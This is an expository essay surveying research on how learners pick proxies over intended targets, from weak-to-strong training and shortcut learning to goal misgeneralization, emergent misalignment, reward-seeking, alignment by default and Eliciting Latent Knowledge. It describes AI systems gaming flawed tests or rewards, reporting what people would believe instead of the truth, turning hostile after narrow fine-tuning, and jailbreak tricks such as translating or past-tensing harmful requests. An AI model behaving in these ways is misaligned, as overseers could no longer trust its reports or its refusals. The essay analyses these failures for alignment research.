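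Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student reaches nearly perfect accuracy early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the teacher's wrong labels. This result also depends on having enough images that contain both clues. In their experiments, the student's accuracy fell back almost to the teacher's level when they kept training until it fitted every label, but they did not prove that this happens. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in accuracy in language models.

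*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a student would reach the target if it had unlimited data. It models a language model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas. The strong model can already answer well in each persona but uses them in the wrong proportions. The weak teacher uses the desired persona but answers less well.

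Somerstep and colleagues prove that two common methods do not converge on the target under these assumptions. The first, training directly on the teacher's labels, passes on some of the teacher's errors. The second, *label refinement*, gives the strong model some of the teacher's examples and has it write new answers. The examples help the model infer which persona is wanted, but it usually still gives some weight to other personas, so its answers remain biased.

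A third procedure does converge. It estimates the personas separately, taking their proportions from the weak teacher and the answers from the strong model. It works only if the personas are distinct enough to identify and to match between the two models, and Somerstep and colleagues call it idealised. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model, direct training reduced accuracy, refinement preserved accuracy but only partly taught the persona, and a version of the third procedure preserved accuracy and taught the persona. The proof does not rule out a student that outperforms its teacher, since a method can improve on the labels without reaching the target.

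Some researchers try to stop the student from inheriting the teacher's errors by choosing which labels to use. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a student to predict whether it already knows the answer to a question. Where it probably does, they use its own answer instead of the teacher's, and they adjust the remaining labels towards those of similar questions. Their student was Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, and one of their teachers was the much older and smaller GPT-2. The table gives the share of the gap recovered on three sets of questions.

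| Training method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Selective labels | 65% | 15% | 35% |

On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than its teacher (62.2 per cent against 64.9). Reinforcing a student's own answers helps only if they tend to be right when the student and teacher disagree. The selective method did better on all three, but it needs true labels from other tasks to learn when the student can answer correctly.

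Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead use the teacher's hidden states to predict whether each of its labels is correct, and keep only the most trustworthy labels. They also need true labels from related tasks, and their predictor became less reliable when the task format changed. On general-knowledge tests, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8 per cent without training, 74.7 after training on randomly chosen teacher labels, 80.9 on trusted labels and 81.2 on true labels.

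Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 12 per cent for the random labels and 96 per cent for the trusted ones. Burns and colleagues measure it from the teacher's score, here 43.1. By that measure, the student would have recovered 81 per cent of the gap before any training. A high figure can therefore reflect what the student could already do, and comparing the trained student with the untrained one shows how much the labels contributed.

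### People as the weak teachers

Burns and colleagues list two main ways their experiments may make the human case look easier than it is. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing, whereas the students in these experiments had not practised predicting small models. The test that added the teacher's answer to each question suggests how much this could matter, though it is an extreme case because no real model can predict people perfectly.

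A student that predicts people well could learn to give the answers they would approve of. In Dragan's restaurant example, the user approved of a reservation because she could not see that the assistant had taken it from someone else. If people consistently rate such cases highly, a model that has learned "what the user will approve of" fits the ratings better than one that has learned "what the user would want if she knew everything". Ratings of similar cases may well be wrong too, because the user lacks the same information each time.

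The other concern is that the large models had probably seen people perform many of the test tasks in their pretraining data. Abilities beyond those of any person would not appear there so directly and could be harder to bring out. One experiment partly addresses this concern by using image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures as the students. Their teacher, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was right on 56.6 per cent of pictures, and the better student reached 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9. A student can therefore sometimes outperform its teacher without having seen explicit examples of the task in pretraining. But people can label those pictures easily, so the experiment does not show that weak labels can bring out an ability no person has.

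People's labels may also be reliable mainly on easy cases. In one experiment, models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles with correct answers improved on puzzles overall but did no better on the hardest ones than models without fine-tuning.

The researchers also used true labels repeatedly to compare methods during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the yes/no tasks until the end. On a task that no person can judge, there would be no true labels for choosing a method, deciding when to stop training or calculating how much of the gap a student had recovered.

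## Which feature a learner picks up when several fit

When several rules fit the training labels equally well, which one a learner learns depends on its inductive bias. Neural networks tend to favor simple rules and to rely on features that are easy to extract or appear often in training.

### Ease of extraction and frequency

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the training label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. For a model that judges programs, a conventional layout is highly available because it is visible in the text. Correctness is less available because the model may have to work out what the code does.

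A small calculation shows why availability matters. Suppose a model adds up two features, each of which is +1 in every case labelled "accept" and −1 in every case labelled "reject", but the first is multiplied by three before it reaches the model. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If both weights start at zero, the first grows three times as fast as the second. Because it also multiplies a signal three times as large, the first feature's contribution to the output grows nine times as fast. By the time the model fits the labels, 90 per cent of its output comes from the first feature. The weights then stop changing because no error remains, and if the features later disagree, the model's output follows the first.

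If some training cases separate the features, a linear model like this one can eventually correct its weights, but networks with nonlinear layers do so less completely. Hermann and colleagues generated artificial cases with two features and varied how predictive and how available each one was. When each feature indicated the right label 90 per cent of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. If it was sufficiently more available, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, the network likewise relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

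Researchers can partly predict which feature a network will learn. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), when several features predict the label equally well, networks tend to favour the one that is easiest to read from their hidden states before training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures a feature's availability in realistic datasets by how fast a network would learn it.

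A network also learns a more common feature sooner, because that feature receives more training updates (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). Features learned first tend to take up more of the network's internal representation (*Representation biases*, 2025). Teaching the harder feature first narrows the gap between easier and harder features, but learning order does not account for all of it. The networks in this work computed both the common and the rare features correctly, so the results show how prominent a feature is inside the network and are only indirect evidence of which feature guides its output.

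How easily a language model extracts a feature depends on its earlier training. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, and found that the models tended to follow the grammatical rule only after abundant pretraining. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 ambiguous examples in a prompt. On some tasks, the original version tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to use meaning. Models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning also tend to rely on features that are easier to extract, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023).

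### Simplicity

*Simplicity bias* is a network's tendency to learn simple functions rather than complicated ones. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites one possible explanation, that many more weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one.

The bias can be extreme. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on pairs of joined pictures. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks relied entirely on the digit, so swapping the car for a truck did not change their answers. The result was the same with larger networks and with several standard remedies.

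Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule's total cost is

bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

where N is the number of training cases, and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the best possible rule does. A simple rule has a low fixed cost, and an accurate one has a low cost per label.

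Suppose a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. It could use the background (100 bits to describe, 0.3 extra bits per label), the bird's body (1,000 bits, 0.1 extra) or the body together with clues to where each photograph came from (10,000 bits, none extra). The background rule needs the fewest bits in total up to 4,500 pictures, the body rule from there to 90,000, and the third rule beyond that, although it may fail on photographs from a new place. More data can therefore lead a learner first to the target and later away from it. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits with watermarks changed features in the order the theory predicts.

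In this theory, extra data helps only if the intended rule predicts the labels better than the shortcut does. If the two predict equally well, more data raises their penalties equally, and the simpler rule keeps the lower total. If the labels come from the proxy itself, extra cases where the proxy and the target differ favour the proxy.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers call a feature like the background a *shortcut* because it works in training but fails elsewhere. Many early examples came from image classifiers. Networks that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified objects mainly by texture, whereas people use shape.

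Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) show in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that these networks had often learned the intended feature. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by placing photographs of birds on separate backgrounds. In one version, every water bird in training appeared over water and every land bird over land. The trained network classified only 38.4 per cent of pictures correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored about 94 per cent on the type of bird it classified less accurately. A network trained on birds without backgrounds scored 95.5 per cent.

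The last layer of such a network multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers unchanged and retrained only the last one, on a small set in which birds and backgrounds were unrelated. In the standard version of Waterbirds, where 95 per cent of training pictures have the matching background, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background helps with typical pictures. The method needs extra information, since the small set contains many correctly labelled distinguishing cases.

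The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognize birds there. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on joined pictures like Shah's, each pairing a digit with a coat or a dress. When the digit always matched the garment in training, the network got every picture wrong in the worst group of mismatched pairs. A new classifier could still identify the garment from the network's hidden states with high accuracy.

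This worked less well for the cars and trucks when the digit matched them perfectly in training, but it worked as well once 1 per cent of training pictures broke the match. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reanalysed that task by isolating the strongest components of the trained networks, and found that they do generally respond to the vehicle. How much of an unused feature appears to survive may therefore depend on how researchers look for it.

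Retraining the last layer also has limits. When texture and shape pointed to different objects, a standard ImageNet network chose the object that matched the shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training a whole network on those pictures produced a figure of 81.4 per cent.

### The coin at the end of the level

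A learner that acts can pick up a shortcut as its goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on a wide variety of levels, all with the coin at the far right. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin.

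The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skills and applied them to a goal that had coincided with the coin only in training. The training levels were limited, but the reward was correct throughout, because the agent always received it for collecting the coin and never for merely reaching the end.

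An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels and found that it collected the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A baseline agent collected it 55.50 per cent of the time, and the small difference may only be because the trained agent is better at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. If running right catches the coin in about half of such levels, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost only about 1 per cent of its reward, which was apparently enough to change what it learned. The training positions also need not cover the whole level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over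 the rightmost fifth of each level then found coins anywhere.

A small share of training cases that separate the proxy from the target may not be enough to rule out the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training in which a share α of levels separates the proxy goal from the true one. If scores range from 0 to 1, an agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. With one such level in a thousand, the loss is at most 0.001. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore produce this agent when α is no larger than ε. Their theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Some training methods instead prioritize the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

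Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training data had never separated colour from shape, so neither choice was wrong by that data. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful, it sought out more than it could use.

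Different parts of the same agent can learn different substitutes for the target. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The component that chose actions had therefore learned to run right, even though the other had learned to assign high value to the wall.

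### Right answers by unintended rules

More capable models also find rules that their testers did not intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on 480 puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and had to state their rule as well as their answer.

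In one puzzle, where numbers represented colours, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the numbers that appeared least often and returning the second smallest of them. That rule fits all the examples and gives the right answer on the test grid, but it depends on the arbitrary numbering of the colours, so renumbering them could break it.

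When it could use code as a tool, OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 75.6 per cent of puzzles, compared with 73 per cent for people. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people.

The comparison with people is less secure than these figures suggest. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 per cent of the human rules for correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26 per cent. People also saw the tasks as pictures, while the models received them as numbers. But the human rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often, which supports the idea that people were using different concepts. A model may not have followed the rule it stated, but its answer matched the rule in over 90 per cent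 of the cases the researchers checked. Newer models, which the study did not test, have since replaced all three.

The gap reversed when the models received pictures. The model o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent. Counting correct answers can therefore lead us to miss a concept that a model has, as well as to credit it with one it lacks.

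### A broad trait from narrow data

Shortcuts are often narrower than the target, but the easiest rule to learn can also be much broader than the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some answers said that AI systems should rule over people.

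A model trained on the flawed code could learn at least two rules that fit the examples. It could learn to write insecure code when asked for code, or to act like an assistant that wishes its users harm. Both rules fit because the examples contained only requests for code. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become hostile, presumably because they no longer suggested an ill-intentioned assistant.

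Anna Soligo and colleagues trained smaller models on data such as bad medical advice to find out why models learn the broad rule when a narrow one would also fit. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The broad solution was easier to learn in the sense that it fitted the training data equally well with a smaller change to the model's weights and held up better when they added random noise to those weights.

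General malice is probably easier to learn than malice confined to medicine because the human writing used in pretraining has many characters who are malicious in general and few who are helpful about everything except medicine. A separate team at OpenAI found internal features associated with malicious characters that became more active after this kind of fine-tuning. These results come from deliberately harmful examples, but models that learn to exploit faulty rewards can show similar broad effects.

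### The analogy with evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that training tends to produce drives that were only correlated with its objective. Their main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet few people try to leave as many copies as they can. People want sweet food and sex, which led to survival and children in the conditions where these appetites evolved. Modern technology lets people satisfy both appetites without those results. Sucralose tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and contraception allows sex without reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a powerful AI system will have drives that its developers did not choose and could not have predicted.

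Langosco and colleagues draw the same comparison more cautiously. They add that complex environments contain many correlates of any difficult goal, and that some are easier to learn because they provide more frequent feedback. An animal, for example, gets feedback on food every day but hardly ever on how many descendants it has. They cite 2010 work by Satinder Singh and colleagues in which agents with limited experience often scored higher on the true reward when they trained on a proxy for it.

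Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that evolution selects genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts the trained network directly. The genes build a brain with a learning system and some innate rewards, and the person then acquires values over a lifetime. On this view, a person's upbringing is a better comparison for training than evolution is. Steven Byrnes makes a related point in a discussion of Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The reward that a brain learns from during life involves things like hunger, sex and friendship, and was never genetic fitness. A taste for sweetness therefore shows a mismatch between evolution's criterion and the brain's rewards, rather than a learner's failure to acquire the goal that its own rewards specify.

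Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not have adopted it as a goal, while a language model may already have the concept its trainers want. Evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model and add the cases it gets wrong to its training data. Selective breeding may be a closer comparison to training, and breeders have made dogs reliably friendlier to people than wolves are.

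These objections weaken evolution as evidence about AI training, but the claim that training can lead a learner to pursue a correlate of the target no longer depends on evolution, because CoinRun shows this happening with gradient descent and a correct reward. CoinRun gives less support to the claim that developers cannot predict or prevent the result, since moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the experimenters knew which correlate to look for.

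### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner begins by observing that, during training, reward makes the actions that earned it more likely in similar situations. This process does not require the agent to think about reward, although engineers often describe agents as trying to maximise it.

He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that the button changes its behaviour. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened the habit of seeking button presses. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would also have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it might change what the robot cares about.

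Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every level is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. He also cites evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Proofs that some learning methods reach the policy with the highest reward assume that the agent tries everything often enough, and a real agent that did so might destroy itself. Turner limits his claim to a family of common training methods and expects that agents may still care about reward to a lesser degree.

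In the same discussion, Paul Christiano replies that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. He also considers humans weak evidence for Turner's view, because human desires come from much more than a search for behaviour that earns reward.

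Christiano also doubts that an agent would come to want task completion instead of reward just because it cannot try everything. He thinks reward would have to match task completion perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Byrnes, who defends part of Turner's position, answers that if the two coincide in an agent's early experience, the agent may come to want either or both. An agent that wants to complete the task and understands its situation may then avoid experiences that would change its aims. Lukas Finnveden replies that if an agent trained on human ratings can nearly always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate highest, training will keep pushing it to do so. Byrnes agrees, other things being equal, but notes that other pressures in training may outweigh a small gain in reward.

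CoinRun cannot settle the dispute, because its reward had no errors to exploit and its agent was too simple to reason about rewards. On Turner's account, a program-writing model rewarded mainly for correct programs could develop a habit of writing correct code and would have little incentive to look for gaps in the tests. On Christiano's account, each wrong program that passes the tests gives the model an incentive to look for gaps, and the more accurately it can predict the tests, the more often it will find them.

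## When the learner already has the concept

A language model reads a lot of code, along with bug reports and arguments about code, before it is ever rewarded for passing tests. If pretraining leaves it with a usable concept of a correct program, training on tests only has to select that concept from everything else the model has learned. This should take less data than teaching the concept from scratch, and might tolerate more errors in the tests.

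Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives the most developed version of this argument. Its target concept is human values, but the same steps apply to correct programs.

### How a proxy could select the target

Wentworth asks what it would mean for a system that only makes predictions to know human values. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict everything she does, so it must contain her values in some form. But a trainer who wanted another system to pursue those values would have no way to pick them out of the simulation. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest would contain trees, but the trainer would have no way to tell which parts of it were trees.

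In many real networks trained only to predict, the concept "tree" corresponds to a single neuron or to one direction in the hidden states. Wentworth's explanation is that a real network lacks the capacity to track molecules, so it uses summaries, and "tree" is a very good one. In 2020 he estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

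The next stage is training on data about what people want, such as ratings. These data are always a proxy for human values. But a learner that starts from the pretrained network already has a concept of those values and can use it to predict most of the ratings.

For this to work, the data must be good enough to show the learner that the target concept is worth using, but noisy enough that the learner never figures out how people produced the data. Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

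The description-length formula from the previous section, in which the rule with the lowest total cost in bits wins, shows what the window could look like. Suppose the labels come from a weak set of tests, and a pretrained model can choose among three rules, with invented costs:

| Rule: accept a program if it | Bits to describe | Extra bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| looks conventional | 10 | 0.3 |
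| is correct | 20 | 0.05 |
| passes these particular tests | 1,000 | 0 |

The learner acquires the first rule with up to 40 labels, correctness with between 40 and 19,600, and the gaps in the tests with more than that. A trainer who stops between 40 and 19,600 labels therefore gets a learner with the target concept, even though the proxy is flawed.

Random noise makes the rules harder to tell apart. If noise cut every figure in the last column to a quarter of its value, the window would run from 160 labels to 78,400. Both ends move by the same factor, so in this example noise only increases the number of labels needed before modelling the tests helps. With enough labels, the random errors average out and the systematic ones become visible.

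Wentworth expected most training objectives in use to miss the window, because even a little data would reveal how they differ from human values. Developers might still find it by trial and error, keeping the systems that seemed to do what people want. But how a system seems to behave is another proxy, and selecting on it favours systems that merely look good. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent, given a simple representation of human values. His overall estimate was about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

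He took the idea seriously anyway because, if it worked, the system would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, whereas methods that infer a reward function would at best approximate those values. Developers could then have the system help design its successors without magnifying an initial error. They would, however, have no sure way to tell whether the approach had worked.

### Natural abstractions

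Behind the first stage is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. In an interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides it into three claims:

- Many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions.
- These are mostly the abstractions that people use.
- They mostly consist of information that is relevant far away from its source.

A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but someone across the room needs to know little about it beyond the six numbers that give its position and orientation. Wentworth's telephone theorem shows that, in worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours, noise wipes out all information over long distances except what is passed along almost perfectly.

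The theorem describes the world, and Wentworth says his mathematics does not yet cover which agents will adopt these abstractions. A learner could in principle perform perfectly while scrambling its inputs into noise and unscrambling them at the end. He therefore expects learners to converge on these abstractions through training that favours solutions that still work after small changes to the data or weights.

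His everyday evidence is how children learn words. If a picture takes up a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible rules for what counts as an apple. A learner with no preference among them would need about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> labelled pictures, yet a baby needs one or two. The baby must already favour a small set of candidate concepts, and adults must mostly attach words to concepts in that set. This is good evidence that people share such preferences with each other, but weaker evidence about whether a neural network shares them.

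Wentworth has since clarified that he is confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, and he has raised his probability for that claim from 70 per cent to at least 85. He is much less sure about human values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. This matters for the second stage, because proxy data can't select a representation of the target that the model doesn't have. But if the model has the concepts that make up the target, it still needs fewer labels to learn the target than if it had to build it from raw data. For example, a model that already has the concepts of a list, an order and a duplicate has less to learn about correct sorting programs.

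In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the hypothesis basically fails. He thinks Yudkowsky expects it to fail, and that this explains most of their disagreement about AI risk. He writes that if human concepts could not be faithfully translated into an AI system's own, no instruction could reliably convey what people mean.

Yudkowsky replies that he would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of an electron inside an AI system, because electrons are part of the environment that any predictor has to model. He expects much larger differences in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, since a system with no equivalent of effort may have no use for it. He considers human values heavily reflective. Another participant answers that predicting people requires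 modelling what goes on inside them, so a good predictor should represent human values fairly explicitly too.

The concept of a correct program falls somewhere between the concept of an electron and the concept of a value. Whether a program returns a sorted list is a fact about the program, but whether it does what the description asks can depend on what the person who wrote the description had in mind.

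Comparisons between networks give the hypothesis partial support. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) compared which items different networks represent as similar. More capable vision models agreed more with each other, and more capable language models agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had learned from text. But agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

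Some evidence points the other way. Image networks relied on texture where people use shape, and o3 solved puzzles about colour with rules about the numbers that stood for the colours. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) report that a language model's linear representations can change dramatically over a conversation. None of these studies directly tested a concept like "what the user wants", which is the kind the argument depends on.

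### Concepts that fit the proxy better

The main objection to Wentworth's argument applies even if the model has the target concept. A model that predicts well enough to represent human values will also represent what people say about their values, and probably what several different groups say. If the training data record what people say, those concepts will fit the data better than the values themselves. When a reader made this point, Wentworth agreed and said it was the source of his 10 to 20 per cent estimate.

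In the example with the tests, the rule "passes these particular tests" took 1,000 bits to specify because the model had to learn the tests' gaps from scratch. But pretraining data contain many tests, so the model may already have a concept of the tests that programmers usually write. Specifying that concept would take perhaps 25 bits, plus 0.01 extra bits per label because these tests are slightly unusual. Correctness then takes the fewest total bits only between 40 and 125 labels. Pretraining has made both the target and something very close to the proxy easy to select.

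Wentworth gives a reason to think the gap between these concepts is large for human values. He says in the AXRP interview that people often have no idea what they like. Someone who names kale salad as a favourite food may be describing what sounds good to other people. A model that predicts both what people say they like and what they eat needs a separate concept for each, and a questionnaire selects the concept of what people say they like.

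There is good reason to expect a capable model to represent the target, because the target is useful for predicting the proxy. Similarly, a teacher can better predict students' mistakes on a mathematics problem if she knows the right answer, but she can use it this way without wanting students to make or avoid those mistakes. A model could likewise use its concept of correctness to predict which programs will pass.

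An easily available proxy can strongly influence what a learner learns. When Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into each question, their students recovered almost none of the performance gap.

### The translator and the simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu develop the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating complicated machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The video the predictor forecasts looks normal, but the predictor may still represent the theft, because it has to model what happens in the vault.

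The developers therefore add a second part, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people can work out the answers themselves. At least two reporters would do well in this training:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports it.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and reports that.

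When a thief has fooled the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people answered every training question correctly, the two reporters fit the labels equally well, just as correctness and passing the tests did on the four original kinds of program. If people were fooled on even one training question, the label for that question matches the simulator's answer and not the translator's.

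With correct labels, whether the learner becomes a translator or a simulator depends on its inductive bias, and it is not obvious which is simpler. The translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones. This conversion is short if the predictor represents the diamond's location as directly as other networks represent "tree", but it could be long if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, and it could get longer as the predictor improves. The simulator needs a model of how people form beliefs from what they see. That model does not have to grow as the predictor understands vaults better, and a predictor that learned from human writing may already contain most of it.

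The natural abstraction hypothesis would therefore make the translator simpler, because it rules out the worst case, in which the predictor has no concept of a diamond. But the translator might still not be the simplest option, because the predictor also models people's beliefs, and a concept of those beliefs could be just as easy to find.

Developers could also bias training towards fast computation by penalising slow reporters, since working through a person's reasoning may take longer than looking up an answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider such penalties and find none that guarantees the translator. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show which reporter ordinary training would usually produce.

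The same problem applies to Wentworth's window. Noisy answers might keep the reporter from learning exactly when people make mistakes, but training on them does not favor reporting the truth over reporting what an approximate model of human belief predicts.

### The argument from jailbreaks

More recently, Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) defends the optimistic view, arguing that later training works because it selects from norms the model has already learned from human writing. On this view, the failures of AI agents resemble those of overworked, undersupervised employees, and similar remedies should help, such as clearer instructions, better review and rewards for admitting partial failure.

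*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (blog post, February 2026) argues that current models already provide a test. Developers train chatbots to refuse seriously harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. The rule against helping people do obvious serious harm should be among the easiest targets to acquire, because it is simple and common in human writing, and developers reinforce it heavily and have strong reasons to get it right. In clear cases, no trainer rewarded the harmful answer, and models apparently recognise a request as harmful even while they comply. Yet people keep finding new jailbreaks soon after developers block the old ones. The post concludes that models understand the rule but learned narrower cues for when to refuse, which would be goal misgeneralization.

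This argument is about the selection stage. It assumes that the model has the concept, so it is compatible with everything Wentworth says about representation.

One alternative explanation from critics in the comments under the post is that a language model can play many characters, and some jailbreaks switch it from the helpful assistant to a character without scruples. The assistant character may have the right values but not be the one answering. Jeremy Andreoletti replies that what matters is whether the whole model is safe. He takes the optimistic view to predict that an aligned character is easy both to train and to make dominant. He considers jailbreaks weak evidence against the first prediction and strong evidence against the second.

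Other jailbreaks rely on a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do. A model that believes the story has misjudged the facts, and the trick works only because the model responds to moral reasons. *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"* argues more broadly that such exploits are ways for users to misuse a model, and that con artists also get people to act against their values.

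These replies explain some jailbreaks better than others. A false story changes what a well-meaning assistant should do, but translating a harmful request or putting it in the past tense does not. A model that gives a useful answer to the translated request has understood it, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for its failure to refuse. These cases are good evidence that training did not make the model's refusals depend on its full understanding of harm. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because people find them by searching for failures.

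### Rewards that contain no information

If a model already has most of what a task requires, training might improve it even when the proxy carries no information about the target. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by rewarding answers to mathematics problems at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had trained heavily on mathematics, gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from rewards for correct answers. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

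About three-quarters of Qwen's improvement therefore did not depend on the rewards being correct. A developer who saw only the 29.1-point gain might have credited the rewards with teaching the model mathematics. A run with random rewards is a useful control for such claims, including claims that a flawed proxy was good enough.

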